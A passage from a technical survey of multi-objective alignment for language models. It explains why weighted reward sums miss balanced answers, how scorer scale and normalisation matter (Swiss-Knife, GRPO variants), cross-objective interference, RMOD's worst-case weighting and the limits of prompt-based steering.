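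Suppose a method returned A for 77% of prompts and D for the other 23%. Its average scores would be about (0.80, 0.53), as helpful as B and more concise. The weighted sum of those averages is an average of A's and D's weighted sums, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Either A or D must therefore beat B, whatever the weights. The same argument applies to C, because a nearly even mixture of A and D averages (0.62, 0.68).

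In the standard terms, given in *ParetoChat* (2026), A and D are *supported* points of the Pareto front, and B and C are *unsupported*. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the limit geometrically. On a plot of helpfulness against conciseness, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights fix its slope. The winner is the last answer the line touches as it slides outward. That can be A or D, but not B or C, because they lie behind the line that joins A and D.

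Average scores can hide the problem, as they did earlier for a method that gave A to half its prompts and D to the other half. A weighted sum produces that mixture at w ≈ 0.458, where A and D tie, if the software breaks ties at random. Sampling at the same weight gives a similar mixture. If the frozen model is equally likely to write any of the four answers and β is 0.01, steering produces A and D 44% of the time each, B 10% and C 2%. The average scores are 0.64 for helpfulness and 0.66 for conciseness, but nearly nine in ten answers are lopsided.

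B can still be the most likely output if the frozen model strongly favours it, as in the earlier case where the model made B six times as likely as A. But at every setting of the weights, the reward multiplies the probability of A or D by a larger factor than that of B.

Selecting an unsupported answer requires a different rule. The rules from the first example, a minimum for conciseness or the highest worst score, select B and C. *DARC* (2026) proves a related result for choosing among a finite set of candidate responses. Setting a minimum for one quantity and optimising the other yields a Pareto-optimal candidate, and a weighted sum can match that choice if the candidate is supported.

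Another option is to transform the scores nonlinearly before adding them. Taking logarithms makes B the winner at equal weights and C the winner when w is between about 0.37 and 0.46. Multiplying every conciseness score by ten, by contrast, would only move the value of w at which the winner changes from A to D. Logarithms penalise low scores heavily, but they require positive scores, and the result depends on where each scale has its zero.

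None of this matters if the objectives barely trade off. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which searches for better software to run AI agents, started one search with two designs on the Pareto front and ended with a single design that was best on both objectives. There was therefore no balanced compromise that a weighted sum could have missed.

### A scorer that hardly counts

Even for supported answers, the weights may be misleading because separately trained scorers, such as GenARM's reward models, can differ in scale. Suppose the conciseness scorer used a scale one tenth as large, so that A scored 0.040 and D scored 0.095. D would then win only if conciseness had a weight above 0.92. A user who asked for 90% conciseness and 10% helpfulness would get A, the least concise of the four.

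Karmakar and colleagues designed Swiss-Knife to deal with this. For one batch of candidates, let b_k be the mean of scorer k's scores, a_k their standard deviation, and z_k a candidate's distance from the mean in standard deviations. The candidate's raw score is then r_k = a_k z_k + b_k, and the weighted sum is

w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K = (w₁a₁)z₁ + … + (w_K a_K)z_K + constant

The constant doesn't affect the choice, so a scorer's influence is its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores.

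The scorers in Swiss-Knife differ widely in spread. Each is a LoRA addition to a shared 7-billion-parameter model, tuned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The score compares the log-probability of a candidate with and without the addition, averages the difference over tokens and multiplies it by 0.1. At equal weights, Karmakar and colleagues calculate the following influence:

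| Scorer | Median spread within a batch | Influence at a weight of one third | Weight needed for equal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.0050 | 52.2% | 0.12 |
| Helpfulness | 0.0035 | 39.0% | 0.16 |
| Honesty | 0.0008 | 8.9% | 0.72 |

Dividing each target weight by the spread gives the last column. A builder could correct the weights by hand this way, much as Xu and colleagues did when they let the harmlessness coefficient in GenARM go up to 5. But the spreads vary between batches, and replacing a scorer would require a new calculation.

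Swiss-Knife instead normalises each scorer within every batch, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that each scorer's coefficient equals its weight. In the example with the shrunken conciseness scale, normalising moves the switch between A and D from w ≈ 0.08 to w ≈ 0.50, but still no weight selects B or C. Karmakar and colleagues prove that in every case normalising changes which weights select a supported answer, but not which answers are supported.

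Normalising can also amplify noise. If seven candidates are equally honest, the small differences in their honesty scores are noise, and dividing by the tiny spread gives that noise as much influence as a real difference in helpfulness. A builder should therefore check that a scorer with a small spread still ranks answers sensibly.

### How Swiss-Knife chooses

At each step of an answer, a separate 3-billion-parameter model, the *drafter*, proposes seven continuations. After scoring and normalising them, the software compares them in pairs. The probability that candidate i beats candidate j is

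Φ(Δ / s)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into a 50% chance. Δ is the average of the difference in the drafter's mean log-probability per token and the difference in the weighted, normalised scores. The divisor s grows with the scorers' uncertainty about the two candidates, so an uncertain lead counts for less. Over five rounds, the software pairs candidates with similar ratings and updates the ratings much as chess federations do. It then picks a continuation at random, giving higher probability to those with high ratings and scores.

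Karmakar and colleagues derive this kind of comparison from six requirements. For example, adding a constant to every score must not change the ranking, and an unreliable score must affect a rating less than a reliable one. To prove that only such comparisons meet these requirements, they make one further, explicit assumption about how uncertainty enters.

They also prove that Swiss-Knife is less sensitive to scoring errors than picking the highest score. When the top two scores are close, errors slightly larger than half the gap can change which one is highest. With Swiss-Knife, a small error changes the selection probabilities by at most a proportionally small amount. Much of this protection comes from the random choice at the end, since a random choice whose probabilities vary smoothly with the scores would have a similar guarantee without a tournament.

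In a test on 125 harmlessness prompts, average toxicity was 0.047 with the uncertain matches and 0.089 when the higher-scoring candidate always won its match. Shuffling the uncertainty estimates among the candidates made no detectable difference, but setting them all to zero gave worse results than shuffling. The benefit therefore seems to come from making match outcomes less certain in general, rather than from identifying which scores are wrong.

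### What the Swiss-Knife experiments support

The main test used 120 prompts at each of seven weight settings, with another language model as the judge. Swiss-Knife's harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty was 0.797, against 0.750 for the unsteered model. Quality rose from 0.696 to 0.800 and honesty from 0.651 to 0.677, while safety fell from 0.975 to 0.964. Steering may not account for all of the improvement, because the drafter, an instruction-tuned model, generates Swiss-Knife's text, while the unsteered comparison is the larger model that the scorers build on. Karmakar and colleagues don't report how the drafter scores on its own.

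Changing the weights barely changed the output. Across the seven settings, the harmonic mean varied by 0.028, compared with 0.030 for the unsteered model, which ignores the weights. The honesty score was 0.649 when honesty had all the weight, but 0.694 when helpfulness and harmlessness shared all of it. The rank correlation between requested weights and achieved scores was only 0.21, which is not statistically significant.

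The final choice only weakly favors better candidates, which may explain part of this. Suppose the seven candidates are evenly spaced, their ratings and scores agree, and uncertainty is equal. At the main test's settings, the best candidate then has a 23% chance of being selected and the worst has 8%, compared with 14% each if all seven were equally likely.

To test normalisation, Karmakar and colleagues switched it off and repeated the experiment on half the prompts, which gave 420 paired results:

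| Measure | With normalisation | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 0.741 | 0.524 |
| Quality | 0.792 | 0.596 |
| Honesty | 0.660 | 0.414 |
| Safety | 0.963 | 0.971 |

The 0.741 is lower than the 0.797 in the main test largely because it is the average of the individual answers' harmonic means. The harmonic mean of the three averages in the same column is 0.786.

The losses fit the measured spreads. Honesty, which had the smallest spread, fell most, and safety, which had the largest, didn't fall significantly. Karmakar and colleagues take this as confirmation that the stronger scorers had outweighed the honesty scorer.

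Their detailed results suggest another cause. When one scorer has all the weight, the others have no influence, so a mismatch between scorers can't do any harm. But without normalisation, honesty scored only 0.396 even when the honesty scorer had all the weight. In the normalised runs of the main test, honesty averaged 0.675 over the three settings that gave that scorer no weight. Losing the scorer's influence therefore can't explain most of the drop.

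A more likely explanation is a second effect that Karmakar and colleagues report. Without normalisation, the tournament ratings outweighed the direct scores in the final choice by a median factor of 524, whereas the two normally had about equal weight. The experiment removed every normalisation step at once, so, as they acknowledge, it can't separate the effects of the individual steps. It shows that this system needs normalisation, but not how much balance was lost because of the unequal spreads.

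Training provides more direct evidence for putting rewards on a common scale. In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, a model writes a group of answers to each prompt and learns to favour those with above-average total reward. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that this favours whichever reward has the highest variance, and corrects it by rescaling each reward. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward before adding them. If only the total were normalised, two answers with totals of 0 and 1 would get the same values as two with totals of 0 and 2, so meeting two requirements would earn no more than meeting one.

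*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) compared the two approaches on a tool-calling task. One reward measured correctness on a continuous scale, and the other was all or nothing for using the right format. With the raw sum, formatting didn't improve until step 25 of training. With each reward normalised, formatting improved sooner but still levelled off before full compliance.

Part of the reason is that when normalised scores are added together, a high score on one objective can still offset a low score on another. An answer two standard deviations above average on one objective and two below on another ties with an answer that is average on both. Montero and colleagues call this *constraint neglect*. After training with normalised rewards, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.1% for communication quality on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, but only 12.3% for completeness.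 Completeness may be harder, so the gap alone doesn't prove neglect. Still, normalising the scores doesn't guarantee balanced results. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly describes normalisation as an implicit form of weighting that leaves conflicts between preferences in place.

### Objectives that pull against each other

The frozen model's own answers may trade one objective for another. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a way to predict which objective will lose. They study training, but the idealised update they analyse has the same form as the steering rule, with its step size in place of 1/β. If s is the weighted sum of the rewards, gentle steering changes the average of objective m by approximately

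Cov(r_m, s) / β

The covariance is taken over the answers the frozen model would write. It is positive if answers with an above-average weighted sum also tend to score above average on objective m. When it is negative, steering makes that objective worse. Written out, it is

Cov(r_m, s) = w₁ Cov(r_m, r₁) + … + w_K Cov(r_m, r_K)

One of these terms is the objective's own variance multiplied by its weight, which pushes the objective up. Any other term pushes it down if it is negative. The weighted total never falls, because its covariance with itself is a variance, which can't be negative. The total can therefore rise even while an individual objective falls.

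In the four-answer example, suppose the frozen model is equally likely to write each answer. The variance is 0.0587 for helpfulness and 0.0429 for conciseness, and their covariance is −0.0498. At equal weights, the covariance with the weighted sum is 0.0044 for helpfulness and −0.0035 for conciseness. Dividing these by β = 0.1 gives predicted changes of 0.044 in helpfulness and −0.035 in conciseness. The exact changes are 0.046 and −0.036. Both objectives improve under gentle steering only if the weight on helpfulness is between 0.459 and 0.463, so in practice one of them will nearly always get worse.

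Lu and Jiang find the same kind of loss across many training methods, so the problem is not specific to steering a frozen model. They call it *cross-objective interference* and say it occurs when one objective falls clearly from its peak while another improves. They trained three small models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, and compared ten ways of combining the rewards. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell each time.

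Training on one objective at a time helped rule out general instability. A 1.5-billion-parameter model rewarded for accuracy alone ended with an accuracy of 0.535, compared with 0.359 when all three objectives had equal weights. Rewarding conciseness alone produced answers about two tokens long and an accuracy of zero.

A second experiment combined helpfulness, constraint following (obeying checkable instructions) and conciseness. With nearly equal weights, constraint following rose by 0.19 during training while helpfulness fell by 0.04. Changing the fixed weights mostly moved the loss elsewhere:

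| Weights: helpfulness, constraint following, conciseness | Helpfulness | Constraint following | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |

"Helpfulness" here is a word count, with no added reward beyond 150 words, so it conflicts with conciseness by definition. An answer counts as concise if it is shorter than the running average length in that training run. A model can therefore score well on conciseness even when nearly all its answers approach or exceed 150 words, as in the last row.

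In this experiment, the covariance for helpfulness was close to zero on average and negative for about 42% of prompts, which correctly singled it out as the objective at risk. The covariance did not predict the failure on a summarisation task, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054. The formula describes one small update, but training makes hundreds, and each changes the answers the model writes. Steering a frozen model always starts from the same distribution, so the formula should be more reliable there, provided β is large enough to keep the steering gentle.

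Conflict also depends on the model. Of the 19 cases of interference on mathematics, 18 came from two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. A common check from earlier work, which tests whether the objectives push the model's parameters in opposite directions, found little conflict on any of the three models. Measurements from one frozen model are a poor guide to another, so a builder who replaces the model should repeat them.

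*FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme imbalance in federated training, where several parties train on their own data and share only model updates. The baseline, FedCMOO, sends the gradients for every objective to a central server, which computes one set of weights for everyone. Before training, the model scored 0.85 for conciseness, 0.48 for helpfulness and 0.09 for harmlessness. FedCMOO raised conciseness to 0.93 by making answers very short, but helpfulness reached only 0.50 and harmlessness 0.11.

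With FIRM, each party computes its own weights, and a penalty on uneven weights keeps them from favoring one objective too heavily. The final scores were 0.99, 0.65 and 0.13, better than FedCMOO's on every objective. All three scores could therefore be improved at once, so FedCMOO's method was at fault. FedCMOO also adjusts its weights during training, so adjusting them doesn't by itself prevent this kind of collapse.

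### Telling the causes apart

A builder can run most of the checks on one set of saved answers. The frozen model writes, say, 16 complete answers to each of a few hundred prompts, and the builder saves every scorer's output for each answer. The builder can then re-rank the answers under new weights without generating more.

The first check is to put all the weight on the neglected objective. If people reading the selected answers see no improvement on that objective, adjusting the balance won't help, because either the scorer can't detect the desired quality or the frozen model rarely produces it. If the selected answers do improve but the live system's answers don't, β may be too large.

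The builder checks scale next, because unequal spreads distort the other checks. The builder multiplies the typical spread of each scorer's scores within a prompt by that scorer's weight, then compares the resulting shares with the intended ones. If the mismatch is large, the builder normalises the scores.

After normalising the scores, the builder can change the weights in small steps and see which answer is selected for individual prompts. If the selection jumps between two lopsided answers and skips a more balanced one, this indicates a geometric fault. To check whether any weights would select the balanced answer, the builder can use the calculation for B and C when there are two objectives, and linear programming when there are more. If people would often prefer answers that no weights can select, the system needs a minimum or a worst-case rule instead of the weighted sum.

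On other prompts, each of the 16 answers may be unacceptable on at least one objective. No selection rule can fix that, since every rule chooses from the same answers. The covariances predict which objective will be sacrificed under the current weights, and changing the weights can cause a different one to be sacrificed instead. To avoid sacrificing any objective, the builder has to get different candidates from the frozen model, by generating more or changing the prompt.

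## Raising the objective that is doing worst

A weighted sum requires someone to choose the weights, which isn't always possible. Son and colleagues (ICLR 2026) give three examples: a first-time user has no record of preferences, several people may share an account, and a person's preferences may change. Their method, robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), instead calculates new weights for each block of text, favouring the objectives that are currently doing worst.

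RMOD combines two earlier ideas. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2024) steered a frozen model with a trained value function, token by token or in blocks, and found that value functions for several rewards can be combined during generation. *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), a workshop paper by an overlapping team, proposed maximising the lowest of several rewards and tested this by choosing among complete answers. RMOD also aims to maximise the lowest reward, but does so block by block.

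### From the lowest value to a set of weights

Let V_g(z) be the value function's forecast for objective g once block z is in place. For a distribution p over possible next blocks, let V_g(p) be the average forecast. RMOD's objective is

max over p, min over w: λ · (w₁V₁(p) + … + w_kV_k(p)) − KL(p ‖ p₀)

As before, the weights sum to one and λ takes the place of 1/β. For any given p, minimising over the weights puts all the weight on the objective with the lowest average forecast. Maximising over p therefore raises the lowest average forecast, subject to the usual KL penalty. This is useful when a user's preferences are unknown, because the lowest average forecast is a lower bound on the weighted average for any weights the user might have.

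The expression describes a zero-sum game in which one player picks the distribution and the other picks the weights. Because it is linear in w and concave in p, the minimax theorem allows the minimum and maximum to change places without changing the result. This makes the problem much easier. Once w is fixed, the basic steering rule gives the best p, with forecasts in place of rewards, and the value it achieves is the logarithm of the rule's normalising constant. Only the weights remain to be found:

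w\* = the w that minimises log E_p₀[exp(λ · (w₁V₁(z) + … + w_kV_k(z)))]

This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also global, and it has one unknown per objective instead of one per possible block. Son and colleagues prove that w\* and the matching distribution form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

They also show that after steering with the solution's weights, every objective with a positive weight has the same average value, and any objective with zero weight has an average at least as high. Suppose the frozen model is equally likely to write each of the four answers A to D, so that helpfulness averages 0.67 and conciseness 0.62. At λ = 10, the solution gives helpfulness a weight of 0.44 and conciseness 0.56, and both averages become 0.64. Equal weights at the same strength would raise helpfulness to 0.71 but lower conciseness,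 the lagging objective, to 0.58.

### One block at a time

The exact solution needs a sum over every possible block, so the practical version works with a small sample. Son and colleagues first train the value functions, which share one small network with an output for each objective. They start from a reward model based on GPT-2 and replace its last layer. Training uses 4 of the frozen model's answers per prompt in two of the experiments and 16 in the other. Generation then repeats these steps:

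1. The frozen model writes K candidate blocks of B tokens each.
2. The value functions score every candidate on every objective.
3. Starting from equal weights, the software adjusts the weights several times to approach the minimum, using the K candidates in place of all possible blocks.
4. The software appends the candidate with the highest weighted value.

Each adjustment in step 3 replaces w_g with

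w_g · exp(−η · λ · w_g · M_g)

where η is a step size and M_g is the average over the candidates of exp(λ · (w₁V₁(z) + … + w_kV_k(z))) · V_g(z). The weights then need rescaling so that they sum to one. The exponential in M_g counts a candidate more if the current weights favour it, so M_g reflects how objective g would do after steering. At equal weights, the objectives that would do best lose the most weight. The candidates' scores stay the same throughout, so the adjustments need no further runs of either network and add less than 4.5% to generation time.

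A two-block example shows how this can balance an answer. Suppose the candidates for the next block have forecasts of (0.85, 0.45) and (0.55, 0.65) for helpfulness and conciseness. Conciseness has the lower average, so at small λ the exact solution puts all the weight on it, and the software picks the more concise block. The continuations of that block have forecasts of (0.45, 0.70) and (0.65, 0.60). Now helpfulness has the lower average, so the software picks the more helpful continuation and ends at (0.65, 0.60). With equal weights, the software would have picked (0.85, 0.45) at the start. If the continuations of that block had forecasts of (0.95, 0.38) and (0.75, 0.52), it would then have picked the first and ended with a conciseness of 0.38.

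Son and colleagues observed shifts like this in real answers. In one answer, truthfulness had a large weight for the first two blocks, while the forecast for safety stayed low. Safety then gained weight in the next two blocks.

### Helpful and harmless conversations

All the experiments use Gemma-2-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, as the frozen model. The most informative comparison is with the same block-by-block procedure using fixed equal weights, since only the weights differ.

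The main test uses 1,024 prompts from the dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, with blocks of 16 tokens and λ = 0.5. The worst-case rewards were:

| Candidates per block | RMOD | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 1.27 | 1.12 |

RMOD with 8 candidates did about as well as equal weights did with 16 candidates. With 16 candidates, both methods beat rewarded soups and MOD at each of six weightings. Measured by the reward models, RMOD's worst-case win rate against the unsteered model was over 70%, and it beat the other methods by up to 20%.

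Those reward models also supplied the scores on which the value functions were trained, so the result partly measures how well each method satisfies its own scorers. As a more independent check, Son and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score helpfulness and harmlessness in separate calls. They then recomputed the worst-case win rates:

| Method | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% |
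| Best-of-16, helpfulness reward only | 58.5% |
| Distilled RMOD | 57.9% |
| Equal weights, block by block | 57.6% |
| Best-of-16, equal weights | 57.0% |
| GRPO training on both rewards | 54.6% |
| DPO training on both rewards | 52.8% |
| Best-of-16, highest worst-case reward | 52.6% |
| Best-of-16, harmlessness reward only | 51.1% |

RMOD still comes first, but its lead over equal weights is only 1.5 percentage points. With 1,024 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 20% figure is RMOD's largest lead over any baseline, including some that pursue only one objective, so it doesn't measure the gain over equal weights.

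The best-of-16 results suggest a problem with the scorers. Choosing by helpfulness alone did almost as well as RMOD, even though the judge also scored harmlessness. Choosing the answer with the highest worst-case reward did worse than equal weights with 2, 4, 8 or 16 candidates. Son and colleagues blame this on over-optimisation of the harmlessness reward model, because choosing by harmlessness alone also got worse as the number of candidates rose from 4 to 16. A worst-case rule relies most heavily on whichever scorer gives the lowest score. If that scorer is unreliable, its errors affect the choice more than they would in a weighted sum.

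For the distilled version, Son and colleagues used RMOD to answer 16,000 training prompts, then trained Gemma to imitate the answers. This model writes one answer per prompt without value functions or extra candidates, yet the judge scored it about level with equal-weight steering. Its worst-case reward was 1.00, compared with 1.27 for RMOD and 0.78 for GRPO training on both rewards. It also stayed much closer to the original model than GRPO did, with an estimated KL divergence of 8.5 compared with 336. But the distilled model is no longer frozen, so changing the objectives would mean generating new answers and training again.

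Two pairs of printed answers give some idea of what the scores mean. One prompt was "What do you think is the ugliest part of your body?" With equal weights, the model explained that it has no body and talked briefly about inner beauty, scoring 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. With RMOD, it also discussed beauty standards and suggested where to find support for body-image problems, scoring 1.41 for harmlessness and 1.15 for helpfulness. In the other pair, RMOD's answer scored higher on both objectives.

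In both pairs, RMOD's answer also has the higher total, even though equal weights are supposed to maximise the total. Neither pair is therefore an example of trading away one objective for the best total. Equal weights may have produced a lower total because the value functions made poor forecasts, or because RMOD drew better candidates.

### Five and ten objectives

UltraFeedback covers a wider range of requests, from writing code to finding an analogy. The five objectives are safety, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Steering by instruction-following alone, or by all five at equal weights, reduced safety while improving the other objectives. RMOD improved safety, which had the lowest average, with only small losses on the other objectives. According to the reward models, RMOD gave a better worst-case result than the unsteered model on more than 57% of prompts,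 a smaller advantage than on the conversations. Its worst-case improvement was the largest of the methods compared at block sizes of 4, 16, 32 and 128 tokens, but not at 8.

Son and colleagues also removed safety, leaving four objectives that tend to rise and fall together. RMOD then had a higher average score than equal weights on all four. This is hard to explain as better balance, because a method that scores higher on every objective also scores higher on their sum, which equal weighting is meant to maximise at each block. Perhaps the forecasts for truthfulness, the lowest-scoring objective here, were more reliable than the others, so giving them more weight led to better choices overall. The difference could also be due to chance.

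The largest test uses ValuePrism, a dataset that links everyday situations to human values, rights and duties. The frozen model comments on a situation in one sentence, and another model estimates the probability that the comment supports each value. The ten objectives are autonomy, the right to life, justice, compassion, well-being, duty of care, respect, safety, the right to property and responsibility. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights for every number of objectives tested, but the worst-case reward of both methods fell as more objectives were added.

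Part of that decline is unavoidable, because adding an objective can lower an answer's worst score but never raise it. Some values are also harder to support than others. When Son and colleagues added the values in reverse order, the worst-case reward was already lower with two objectives.

Forecasting errors also matter more as the number of objectives grows. Suppose all the objectives are doing equally well, and each forecast has an independent error of the same typical size. The lowest forecast will then be too low by an average of 1.2 standard deviations with five objectives and 1.5 with ten. The software would shift weight toward an objective that only appears to be lagging. A builder with many objectives should therefore measure how accurate each value function is before letting the lowest forecast control the weights.

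### Balanced averages, lopsided choices

RMOD's final step can still choose badly. Take answers A to D again, and treat each as a candidate for the whole response. The worst-case weights at λ = 10 were 0.44 for helpfulness and 0.56 for conciseness, which give these results:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Conciseness | Weighted value | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
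| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

The software picks D, whose worst score is the lowest. With equal weights, it would have picked A. Changing λ or using a better solver can't make it pick C, because the final step still chooses by a weighted sum.

This is consistent with the theory, which concerns expected values. In the exact version, the software draws a block at random from the steered distribution. Over many draws, A's helpfulness and D's conciseness balance, and both objectives average 0.64. The practical version drops the random draw to save computation and always takes the top candidate, so from these four it would pick D every time.

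Later blocks in an answer can correct earlier ones, as in the two-block example. A 256-token answer written in blocks of 16 tokens has up to fifteen chances for correction, while an answer written as a single block has none. Adjusting the weights still helps with single-block answers, because different prompts get different weights. With 256-token blocks and 16 candidates, RMOD's worst-case reward in the conversation test was 0.80, compared with 0.71 for equal weights. Both are far below the 1.27 that RMOD reached with short blocks.

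If every answer must be balanced, the builder can change the final step to pick the candidate whose lowest value is highest, which would be C. But one bad score would then have more influence than it does in a weighted sum, and the GPT-4o results for best-of-16 show how badly this method can perform with an unreliable scorer. The change is worth making only after people have confirmed that low scores on each objective mean poor answers.

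### Which objective counts as lowest

Because RMOD compares the objectives' levels, it is sensitive to the zero point of each scorer's scale as well as its spread, whereas a sum with fixed weights is sensitive only to the spread. In the four-answer example, when λ is small, such as 0.1, the exact weights all go to conciseness and the software picks D. If 0.2 were added to every conciseness score, the answers would be the same, but conciseness would average 0.82 and helpfulness 0.67, so all the weight would move to helpfulness and the software would pick A.

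For UltraFeedback, Son and colleagues normalised each reward using its mean and standard deviation in the training data. The "lowest" reward is therefore the one with the lowest score relative to its own average, in standard deviations. Suppose safety scores average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02, while helpfulness scores average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10. An answer that scores 0.91 for safety and 0.35 for helpfulness is two standard deviations below average on safety but only half of one below on helpfulness. RMOD would prioritise improving its safety, although in absolute terms the answer is quite safe and not very helpful.

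The builder may want that, since it protects objectives from falling below what the frozen model usually achieves. But if the frozen model is usually unhelpful, an unhelpful answer counts as normal on this scale. Alternatively, people can read a sample of answers and judge, for each objective, which score is barely acceptable and which is excellent. The builder then rescales the scores so that those two points match across objectives. ValuePrism needs less of this work because all ten scores are probabilities from one model, though a 70% chance of supporting autonomy may not be as good as a 70% chance of supporting the right to life.

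### What λ does to the weights

Son and colleagues describe λ as controlling how concentrated the weights are. On the helpful and harmless conversations, they tried values from 0.1 to 10. At low λ the weights stayed nearly equal, and RMOD behaved much like equal-weight steering. At high λ the weights concentrated on harmlessness, the lower-scoring objective.

The exact solution of their own weight problem behaves differently at small λ. Write s for the weighted sum of a block's values. When λ is small,

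log E[exp(λs)] ≈ λ · E[s] + (λ² / 2) · Var(s)

The first term dominates, and minimising an average of the objectives' mean values puts all the weight on the objective with the lowest mean. As λ grows, the variance becomes more important. When objectives conflict, mixing them reduces the variance, so the weights can spread out. There is also an intuitive reason. Weak steering can't raise the lagging objective to the level of the others, so that objective gets all the weight. Strong steering could push it past them, so they need some weight too. The exact weights for the four-answer example show the change:

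| λ | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The nearly equal weights at low λ may therefore come from stopping the adjustments too early. The software starts from equal weights, and the size of each adjustment grows steeply with λ, which appears both as a multiplier and inside an exponential. In this example, the exponent in the first adjustment to the helpfulness weight is about 60,000 times larger at λ = 10 than at λ = 0.1. With the same step size and number of adjustments, the weights would barely change at λ = 0.1.

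Running the rule for longer may not be enough, because its derivation treats the weights as independent, although they must sum to one. If the software only rescales them after each adjustment, positive weights stop changing when w_g · M_g is equal for all objectives. At the true minimum, the M_g themselves are equal for all objectives with positive weights. At λ = 0.1, the four-answer example would settle at weights of about 0.48 for helpfulness and 0.52 for conciseness, when the exact weights are 0 and 1. Subtracting the weighted average of a candidate's values from V_g(z) when computing M_g fixes this. A builder can then test the solver by checking that, as the derivation requires, objectives with positive weights end up with equal steered averages and no objective with zero weight has a lower one.

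The measured results still hold for the procedure as Son and colleagues ran it. But at λ = 0.5 that procedure may have used weights between equal and worst-case, and the exact solution could do better or worse. A more direct way to get such intermediate weights is to penalise movement away from a chosen starting point. *MATO* does this, with the user's own priorities as the starting point.

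## Rebalancing around the user's own priorities, using prompts

The simplest way to steer a frozen model toward several objectives is to list them in the prompt. This requires no reward model or access to the model's probabilities, and adding an objective takes one more sentence. The prompt can also include priorities. The template in *MATO* puts a numerical weight beside each objective and includes an instruction to trade them off in proportion to those weights.

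Listing the user's preferences in the prompt is a strong baseline that any more elaborate method should have to beat. In one of *MATO*'s experiments, Qwen3-8B answered requests that each came with four preferences, and GPT-4o scored the answer on each preference from 1 to 5. The lowest of the four scores averaged 2.34 when the model saw only the request and 3.23 when the prompt also listed the preferences. The best steering method in the comparison added only another 0.19.

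### Where prompting falls short

*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models follow a prompt that asks for two qualities at once. It paired humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. People can tell the qualities in each pair apart and may want to set them separately, for example by asking for a very funny argument that is only slightly persuasive. The prompts asked for each quality at one of five levels, from 0 (absent) to 4 (as strong as possible). Three models wrote arguments, stories and descriptions of structured data, with 75 test cases for each task.

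To measure control over humour, for example, Labroo and colleagues generated a text at each of the five levels. GPT-4.1 compared every pair of texts, in both orders, and picked the funnier one. They ranked the texts by these comparisons and calculated the rank correlation with the requested levels, which is 1 if the texts come out in exactly the requested order and about 0 if the model ignores the request. They did this with humour as the only request, then with persuasiveness held at one level, and then with persuasiveness set at random for each text. Averaging their results over the six qualities and three tasks gives:

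| Model | One quality requested | Second quality held at one level | Second quality set at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-11B | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The size of the drop depends heavily on the model. When the prompt also set a level of persuasiveness, the correlation for humour in stories fell from 0.81 to 0.36 with Llama but only from 0.92 to 0.90 with Qwen. The drop also depends on the qualities requested. Gemma's correlation for clarity in stories fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the prompt also mentioned politeness. Sometimes a model fails to follow a request even on its own. Llama's correlation for clarity in arguments was −0.02 when clarity was the only request. A builder whose model ignores an objective should therefore test that objective alone first.

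Qwen, the largest of the three models, did best, but the models come from different families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Labroo and colleagues tested nothing above 14 billion parameters, and today's strongest models may lose much less. On the other hand, the pairs they tested have no built-in conflict. A model asked for "60% helpfulness, 40% conciseness" has to balance two goals that conflict and also work out what those percentages mean in practice.

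Prompts also lose their effect over a long conversation. In *REAR*'s experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 67.0 out of 100 for respecting a preference the user had stated just before the question. With five other exchanges in between, it scored 13.3, and with a hundred it scored 4.0. There was only one preference, so competing objectives can't explain the drop. An obvious first remedy is to repeat the preferences next to each new question.

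### Turning a prompt into a score

The software can also score a text by comparing its probability with and without an instruction. Users can then amplify an instruction that the model follows too weakly.

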